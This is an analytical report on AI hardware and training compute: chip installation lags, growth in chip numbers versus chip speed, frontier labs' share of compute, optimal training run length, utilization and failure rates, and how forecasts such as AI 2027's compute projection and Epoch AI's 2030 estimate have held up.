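Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready to install, many of which are not yet running. In May 2025, CoreWeave said it took about three months to get delivered hardware working and earning money. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Server makers may also hold the chips for some time before delivering them.

A short lag between sale and installation matters a lot when sales are growing this fast. Nvidia and its rivals had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips start work one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of these were running by then. With a lag of two quarters, it was about 12 million. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which treats one quarter as the reference case.

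A lack of power can make the wait longer. By the earlier section's figures, 1,000 Rubin racks need 215 to 260 megawatts of IT power, so shipments of 1,000 racks a month would use all the capacity of Stargate Abilene's eight buildings in three to four months. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers with seven Rubin racks installed. Nvidia says these can cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready, which often depends on power.

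Alderson estimates at least six months from switching on a chip to finishing a training run on it. Racks that Nvidia delivered in the autumn of 2026 would therefore produce their first large models around the middle of 2027, about a year and a half after Rubin's launch. Labs can train smaller models on them much sooner.

### More chips or better chips

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when demand for the H100 surged after ChatGPT's release. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year includes that surge because it covers the whole period since 2022.

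Epoch AI's data make it possible to split Nvidia's part of this growth into the number of chips and the speed of each:

| Quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

In the first year, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip got slightly slower because of the H20. In the second year, it sold 3% fewer chips but 2.9 times as much compute. Part of the increase in compute per chip came from the US ban on H20 exports in April 2025, which removed slow chips from the average. Excluding the H20, Nvidia sold 1.3 times as many chips in the second year, and the average chip was 2.3 times as fast.

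Over the two years combined, compute grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so faster chips account for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Pilz and colleagues found the same two rates for the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, but they measured 16-bit speed, and Rubin will contribute much less in that format.

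The table also suggests why growth can dip between generations. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's average chip was equivalent to 2.3 H100s, and selling only Blackwell chips would raise that to just 2.5, since the B300 is no faster than the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic. From then until Rubin arrived, nearly all of Nvidia's growth had to come from selling more chips. Some buyers may also put off orders when they know a faster chip is months away. Epoch AI saw signs of slower growth in 2026, but they were not statistically significant, and its data ended in July, before Nvidia had booked any Rubin revenue.

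Rubin should raise the average compute per chip again, and it doesn't need to outsell Blackwell to have a large effect. Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia sells 1,000 Rubin racks a month and about $88 billion of other data center products, as it did in the quarter to October. If 82% of that $88 billion comes from Blackwell Ultra chips at $43,000 each, Nvidia sells about 1.7 million of them. Rubin would then be 11% of the GPUs and 31% of the compute, and the average would rise from 2.5 to 3.2 H100-equivalents per chip. These inputs are rough, especially the price.

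### Performance per dollar

Buyers got about 49% more performance per dollar each year from 2023 through 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, according to Epoch AI. The figure is an average over everything sold in a quarter, weighted by spending and adjusted for inflation, so it depends on how fast buyers moved to better chips as well as how good the chips were.

Almost all of the gain came from the switch to Blackwell. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell's share of all spending on AI chips rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% in the last quarter of 2025. A GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100, Nvidia's 2016 chip, but is about 37 times as cost-effective, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

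Compute grew 2.5x a year and performance per dollar grew 1.49x, so spending on chips must have grown about 70% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about that much. By this calculation, somewhat less than half of the growth in capacity came from cheaper computing and the rest from bigger budgets.

Epoch AI measures performance here by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, rather than in H100-equivalents. This measure counts the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 scores about 30% higher per dollar than the GB200. But the GB300 costs 16% more and has the same 8-bit speed, so a lab that trains in FP8 gets about 14% less speed per dollar from it.

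Google's TPU v6e scores 2.5 times as high as the GB300. The prices are not comparable, because Google pays its manufacturing partner little more than the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. An outside buyer of TPUs would probably see a smaller advantage.

Rubin came too late to be included in these data. At the hourly costs that Ibarra and colleagues estimated, its speed per dollar is 1.8 times the GB200's in 8-bit formats but 18% lower in BF16. Based on the MLPerf results, Rubin provides about 1.3 times as much training per dollar as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 and about the same amount on the other tests. If labs can't move more of their training to low precision, the next jump in performance per dollar will be much smaller than Blackwell's.

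### How much of it the frontier labs use

Most of the world's AI chips are not training frontier models, or even running them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had 20% to 30% of the compute then in operation, according to Epoch AI. The estimate for each company rests on different evidence:

| Company | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity |
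| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo, and Amazon's campus in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its Colossus data centers in Memphis |

These total about 3.4 million, which is 21% of 16 million and 28% of 12 million, so most of the range comes from uncertainty about the installation lag. The compute that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers could add as much as 5 percentage points.

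Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs' share is harder to estimate because the companies use much of that compute for cloud customers and for choosing which ads and posts people see. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns half of the two companies' compute to their frontier labs, which brings the five labs to a little under half of the world total. Epoch calls all of these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

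The labs' share covers research and serving users as well as training, so any one training run uses even less. A lab's capacity can also grow faster than the world's chip sales. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million, while its electrical capacity grew 9.5 times. The remaining factor of 1.8 came from better chips, mainly the move from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch AI derived the computing power from the electrical capacity, so this split depends on its assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting.

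The two largest labs have kept growing quickly. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Growth that outpaces the industry can't last indefinitely. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, they reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as chipmakers and builders can expand the world's total.

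## What reported training runs show about the gain from hardware

Epoch AI finds that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year among 63 frontier models published since 2018. Chipmakers' sales of computing capacity have grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute, because developers also used more chips and ran them for longer.

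### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and it leaves out models fine-tuned from earlier ones. It collected each run's chip type, chip count and length where developers had disclosed them, and fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each factor. It then repeated the fits on 500 random samples of the models to see how much the rates varied.

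| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The shares come from logarithms. The three factors multiply, so their percentage increases can't simply be added up, but the logarithms of the growth rates can:

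share of a factor = ln(its growth rate) ÷ sum of ln(all three growth rates)

Chip speed's share is 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.52 + 0.43), or 27%. It would be 21% with chip speed at the low end of its range and the other two factors at the high end, and 35% if those extremes were reversed.

The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.17 for training compute, because developers disclose different things about different models. For models where all three factors are known, their product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. When Epoch AI looked at the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

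When a developer didn't disclose a training run's number format, Epoch AI generally used the chip's 16-bit rating, so the 1.41 is mostly a trend in 16-bit speed. BF16 ratings rose at nearly the same rate from the H100 to Rubin, 42% a year, while FP8 ratings rose 72% a year. If chip speed had grown 72% a year and the other two factors had grown as before, faster chips would account for 36% of the growth.

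The breakdown leaves out utilization because there is so little data on it. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models, in which it rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% range from 1.0 (no gain) to 1.2. If included, utilization would account for about 7% of the growth. The figures for training compute are also getting harder to check. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* notes that developers of several large models disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

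Training compute for language models alone has grown a little faster, at roughly 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As of September 2026, the largest training run it had estimated was for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Why runs may stop getting longer

A third of the growth came from longer runs, but runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Better chips and training methods keep appearing during a long run, so at some point a lab would do better to start later.

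Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can have by a certain date. If it starts *T* years before that date, its chips and methods will be *T* years old when the run ends. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which multiply to 4.05. The effective compute is then proportional to

*T* × 4.05^(−*T*)

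A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because it has to start earlier. The product is largest at *T* = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest run worth doing. The 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of algorithmic progress. If methods improved 6-fold a year, the best length would fall to under six months, and if they improved 2-fold, it would rise to about a year.

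| Length of the run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

The curve is very flat near its peak. A lab that stops after six months loses only 6% of the effective compute and, for the same start date, can release the model 11 weeks sooner. Competition could therefore keep runs well under nine months.

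Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies that runs should now take seven to eight months, which is hard to reconcile with release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra five months later, in September. The two training runs may have overlapped, or the trend may no longer hold.

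The calculation treats progress as smooth, although new GPU generations arrive in jumps. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to change the result much. The calculation also leaves out the growth of training budgets, because Epoch AI believes a lab can, with some engineering work, add newly bought chips mid-run.

If runs stopped getting longer while chip speed and the number of chips per run kept growing at their past rates, training compute would grow only 2.4-fold a year. To match its past growth, labs would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

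### Models trained on Blackwell

OpenAI has been the most open about its use of Blackwell, partly because Nvidia advertises it.

| Model | Release | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | H100 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Hopper and GB200 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | GB200 only |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GB200, at Stargate Abilene |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs |

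The first three rows come from NVIDIA. Its announcement of gpt-oss named the H100. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the site for GPT-5.5 and says the site runs GB200 systems.

OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer took this to mean 100,000 server racks, but that would be 7.2 million GPUs, more than twice as many Blackwell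 GPUs as Nvidia had shipped by October 2025.

NVIDIA says that Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab also train on Blackwell, and that the video company Runway used it to train GWM-1, a world model that simulates an environment in real time. NVIDIA gives no chip counts for any of these companies.

Blackwell reached customers in volume in late 2024, about a year before the release of GPT-5.2 and about 14 months before that of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of these models trained only on Blackwell. A run on more than 100,000 of the chips took until September 2026, almost two years after the first shipments. Smaller models trained on Blackwell may well have come out earlier. The wait was no shorter with Hopper. Inflection-2, an early large model trained on H100s, appeared in November 2023, 13 months after Nvidia started shipping the chip.

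### No released model from Rubin yet

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced that it trained a released model on Rubin. The only public training results on Rubin are from NVIDIA's MLPerf runs, which last minutes.

Several companies are preparing to use Rubin. CoreWeave said in June that it was the first cloud provider to validate a Rubin rack, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Details Rack-Scale Engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). In July, Ilya Sutskever's startup, Safe Superintelligence, got access to the platform, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, says the company's models have become very good at programming both Blackwell and Rubin GPUs (Harris, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, 2026). The fast version of Astra described in that post still runs on Blackwell.

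OpenAI's next cluster may not use Rubin either. In his post about Astra, Huang added that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next" but did not name the chip. Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene building has about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. At that rate, the site's eight buildings would have about 400,000, so Huang may have meant the rest of Abilene.

If Rubin takes as long as Blackwell did, the first large models trained on it will come out between August and October 2027, 12 to 14 months after the first racks shipped in August 2026. Alderson's figure of six months from installation to a finished run implies a slightly earlier date. Rubin could take less time than Blackwell because customers already have experience with liquid-cooled racks and can run Blackwell's software on Rubin unchanged.

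### Labs that train on Google's and Amazon's chips

Some of the largest training runs don't depend on Nvidia's release schedule. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Amazon trains its Nova models on its own Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both kinds of chip as well as Nvidia GPUs.

Epoch AI's factor of 1.41 for chip speed covers models trained on any hardware, so it measures the gain from AI chips in general. Developers rarely say which chips they used for a particular model, so a separate figure for Nvidia is difficult to calculate. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the compute of five developers: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The largest sites of the last three run on Nvidia chips.

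### Better chips without a bigger run

Comparing GPT-4 with Astra gives a rough measure of the hardware gain within one company. GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites SemiAnalysis. A GB200 GPU performs about 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, eight times as much as an A100's 0.31. Astra also used at least four times as many chips, so the cluster's rated 16-bit speed rose about 32-fold over roughly four years.

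That is 2.4-fold a year, the same as the product of Epoch AI's growth rates for chip speed and chip numbers. But faster chips supplied 60% of this increase on a logarithmic scale, compared with 40% in Epoch AI's data excluding run length. Two runs are too few to show which share is more typical, and GPT-4's figures are unconfirmed. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long Astra's run lasted, so its total compute is unknown.

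Labs don't always use better hardware for a bigger run. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* suggests that OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly and had not yet worked out how to scale post-training. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The title's forecast seems to have been right, since OpenAI calls Astra its largest run.

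A large training run also ties up chips that a company needs for other work. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. Occupying around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", Josh You said, because the company needs them to serve users and run experiments. A pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take 800,000 H100s running for months.

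OpenAI's largest run, Astra, used 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 250,000 H100s. That is about 15% of the estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Single data centers are big enough for much larger runs than developers have reported. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated from 16-bit speeds that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month. At Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that site could have trained Grok 4 in five or six weeks.

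### Utilization in published runs

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B, still one of the best-documented large runs, used about 16,000 H100s and reached 38% to 43% of their rated 16-bit speed. Google reported 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 TPUs in 2022, and ByteDance reported 55% on 12,000 GPUs in 2024. Two runs in 8-bit arithmetic allow a comparison with later chips.

DeepSeek published enough figures to estimate GPU utilization in training DeepSeek-V3. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so each GPU delivered about 340 teraFLOP/s.

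| Run | GPUs | Delivered speed per GPU, teraFLOP/s | Share of BF16 rating | Share of FP8 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, in BF16 | 16,000 H100s | 380–430 | 38–43% | 19–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3, in FP8 | 2,000 H800s | 340 | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, in FP8 | 32,000 H100s | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| Nvidia's test with DeepSeek-V3, earlier | 256 GB200s | 606 | 24% | 12% |
| Nvidia's test with DeepSeek-V3, 2026 | 256 GB300s | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |

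All three production runs on Hopper delivered about the same speed per GPU, although two of them used FP8. Those two trained mixture-of-experts models, which require more communication between GPUs. DeepSeek also used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. These differences may have hidden a gain from FP8.

The last two rows come from Nvidia, which describes the change as roughly a threefold gain in one generation. The chips' ratings explain little of it, since the GB300 is rated faster only in 4-bit arithmetic. Software explains much more, as Nvidia's Megatron Core training software became 1.5 times as fast in six months on the GB300 alone.

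Developers who use other software start from much lower speeds. Over the same six months, Nvidia's work on JAX, the open-source framework that Google created, made DeepSeek-V3 training on 256 GPUs nearly ten times as fast, reaching 1,025 teraFLOP/s per GPU. So six months earlier, JAX users were getting only a little over 100 teraFLOP/s per GPU, about 2% of the 8-bit rating and less than a third of what DeepSeek had achieved on Hopper. TorchTitan, PyTorch's training software, became about six times as fast.

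Rack-scale systems have raised utilization in Nvidia's tests. A GB300 has 4.8 times the training throughput of each of DeepSeek's H800s on the same model, though its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Megatron Core's speed per GPU fell 1.5% when the run grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. No lab has published the utilization of a frontier run on these racks, so it is unknown whether these results would hold on 100,000 GPUs.

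### Interruptions

Hardware failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic restarts kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, so the average loss was at most 19 minutes per interruption.

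That is one interruption for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, and at 19 minutes a stop it would lose about 60% of its time. A run of Astra's size would hardly be practical under those conditions, so OpenAI must have had fewer failures per GPU, recovered from them much faster, or both.

Racks could make failures either less or more disruptive. If a job needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, one broken GPU idles the other 71 until someone repairs it or a spare rack takes over. A lab can avoid this by using 64 GPUs in each rack and keeping eight as spares, but then 11% of its GPUs do no work. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Powers Codex on NVIDIA Systems, Transforming Workflows* makes the only public claim about reliability at this scale. It credits OpenAI's first cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs with new records for reliability, but gives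 no failure rate or other supporting numbers.

### One run on three generations

The chip generations can be compared by how long 100,000 GPUs of each would take to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 35% utilization and with no time lost to failures. H100s in BF16 would deliver 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and finish the run in 1.43 × 10⁷ seconds, or 165 days.

The lower half of the table holds power constant instead of the number of GPUs. Each generation gets 209 megawatts of IT power, which is what 100,000 GB200 GPUs need. That is enough for 144,000 H100s or 58,000 Rubin GPUs running at Max-P.

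| Days to finish | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs, BF16 | 165 | 66 | 41 |
| 100,000 GPUs, FP8 | 83 | 33 | 9 |
| 209 megawatts, BF16 | 115 | 66 | 71 |
| 209 megawatts, FP8 | 57 | 33 | 16 |

With 100,000 GPUs, moving from the GB200 to Rubin shortens training by 25 days in BF16 and 24 days in FP8. With a fixed power supply, training on Rubin would take five days longer than on the GB200 in BF16, but half as long in FP8.

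The FP8 rows are optimistic because they assume 35% of the 8-bit rating, about twice what the Hopper runs achieved. Delivered speeds give a better estimate of the training time. With 100,000 GPUs, the run would take about 169 days at the speed of DeepSeek's Hopper GPUs, 35 days at the GB300's speed in Nvidia's test, and 18 days at Rubin's estimated speed in MLPerf (about 3,200 teraFLOP/s per GPU). That makes Rubin about nine times as fast as Hopper, but the Hopper figure comes from a production run on a reduced version of the chip, and the other two come from short, carefully tuned tests.

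## Forecasts of training compute and the hardware gains they assume

Forecasts of training compute depend on which of the trends behind past runs the forecaster expects to continue. Better chips are one such trend, though usually not the biggest, because forecasters also expect labs to buy more chips and use more of them in a single run.

### How a forecast is built

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, starts from what chipmakers can produce:

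training compute = chip area produced × speed per unit of area × one company's share × the run's share of that × utilization × time

Dean expects the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold a year. Factories can print enough processors but are short of HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Dean also expects speed per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the leading company's share of the world's chips to grow about 1.5-fold. Together, these three factors give the leading company about 3.3 times as much compute each year (Dean rounds to 3.4). If the other factors stay fixed, its training runs grow at the same rate.

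Other forecasters start from money or electricity. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, multiplies the cost of a training system by the speed a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024, works from the power a site can draw. Each starting point needs its own hardware rate:

| Starting point | Matching hardware rate | Gain per year |
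|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced | Speed per unit of area | 1.35× (Dean) |
| Number of chips | Speed per chip | 1.6× (Pilz and colleagues) |
| Spending | Speed per dollar | 1.4× (Nesov) |
| Electricity | Speed per watt | 1.28× (Epoch AI) |

The rate of 1.6 that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers includes the effect of bigger chips. Dean counts the extra silicon as production, so putting 1.6 into Dean's formula would count it twice.

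### What changes between 1.3 and 1.6

The table shows the results for different rates of hardware improvement. It assumes that the largest run of 2026 takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that everything except hardware makes runs 2.5 times as large each year. The last column instead assumes that only hardware is still improving.

| Hardware gain per year | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | Years to a 100-fold larger run | Years if only hardware improves |
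|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 1.4× | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| 1.6× | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 3.3 | 9.8 |

The choice of hardware improvement rate shifts the forecast date of a 100-fold larger training run by about seven months while budgets are growing, but by almost eight years once they stop growing. Forecasts for the next few years therefore depend mostly on spending, while forecasts for the 2030s depend mostly on hardware.

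### The AI 2027 forecast after 20 months

Dean's forecast of the world's compute has held up well. The table compares it with the estimates in earlier sections.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 40 million by autumn |
| Leading company, around the end of 2025 | 9% of the stock, or 1.6 million | OpenAI, 1.7 million |
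| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | Anthropic, almost $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate |
| Power for all AI data centers, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Rubin's speed in BF16 | 6 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s |
| Largest run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest Epoch AI has estimated |

Anthropic's costs were only $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the match on spending was not easy to achieve.

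The power forecast was too low by half. Dean assumed 1,000 watts of data center power per H100, compared with 1,700 in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Power estimates also differ in what they include. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives just over 10 gigawatts for that total, which is about what the chips alone draw.

Dean's forecast was further off on training runs. Dean assumed that the leading company would spend 40% of its compute on them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest run so far, used chips equivalent to about 15% of what the company had at the end of 2025. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Dean's covers all training work over several months, and Astra's total compute is unknown. But the labs got roughly the chips Dean expected, so the shortfall in run size must come mainly from how they used them.

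The rate of hardware improvement depends heavily on the number format used to measure it. Dean guessed that Rubin would be 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell in 16-bit arithmetic, with gains of 1.7-fold from the 3-nanometer process, 1.2-fold from larger dies and 1.1-fold from other improvements. The dies stayed the same size and 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold, but 8-bit speed rose 3.5-fold, which Dean did not foresee.

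Dean got 1.35 a year by dividing a sixfold gain over the H100 by 2.4, to account for extra silicon, and spreading the result over three years. The same calculation with Rubin's actual ratings and twice the H100's die area gives 1.26 a year in BF16 and 1.64 in FP8. So on paper, most of the range from 1.3 to 1.6 depends on whether a lab can train in FP8.

After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of factory capacity to slow the growth in chip area from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Money could ease that shortage, though new factories take years to build. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's 2025 earnings would cover three years of capital spending by TSMC, which makes its chips.

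### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI asked in 2024 how large a run would be feasible by 2030 and found four limits:

| Limit | Largest feasible run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

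Latency limits training runs because their steps have to happen one after another, and each takes some minimum time however many GPUs share the work. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be possible.

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

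The same calculation gives 4.7 gigawatts before rounding if hardware gains are 1.3-fold a year, but only 1.3 gigawatts if they are 1.6-fold. Colossus 2 has nearly that much today, so the forecast's main constraint would almost disappear at the higher rate.

From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's rated 8-bit speed per watt of chip power rose 28% a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed. The first measured gains from Rubin are smaller, so a run of that size may need more than 6 gigawatts unless software improvements make up the difference.

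Power supply has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024, when it allowed for about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers in the United States by 2030. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about that much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* now projects 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, with an upper bound of 780 to 870 gigawatts set by the machines that print the most advanced chips.

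The size of training runs has been harder to check. Epoch AI's trend of 4-fold growth a year, starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the middle of 2025, almost exactly Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. For September 2026, the trend gives 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have needed about six months to reach that total at the utilization Nvidia achieves in its best tests. A typical three-month run would have used about half the compute the trend predicts.

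Epoch AI has since given two reasons why growth could slow, one of which is construction time. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that clusters of that size usually take one to two years and sites above a gigawatt take longer. It estimated that Meta's Hyperion site would be finished in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now projects that this site will be finished earlier, around the start of 2028.

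The other reason is that GPUs have to exchange more data as a run spreads over more of them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a paper by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who estimate that a three-month run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP can't be efficient with present technology, because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI expects a run ten times that size in 2030. Faster memory and links would raise the limit, but Rubin's memory and links improved less than its 8-bit arithmetic did.

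### Nesov's run sizes and the slowdown

Nesov (2026) gives a forecast for each year in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, assuming that a lab spends three months on pretraining and reaches 40% of its chips' 8-bit rating.

| Year of the model | Power used for pretraining, gigawatts | Chips | Pretraining compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | H100 or Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
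| 2028 | 3 | Blackwell | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 | Rubin | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 | Rubin | 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 | Feynman, Nvidia's generation after Rubin | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Compute grows about 170-fold over these five years. Power grows 37-fold, and compute per watt grows 4.6-fold, or 1.36-fold a year. Better chips therefore account for about 30% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Rubin first shipped in 2026, but in this forecast it isn't used to train the largest models until 2029. Labs need time to accumulate enough of a new chip, and they want the newest racks for serving users. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that Nvidia released the GB200 rack in 2024, but gigawatt-scale systems built from it came only in 2026. Smaller models trained on Rubin could appear well before 2029.

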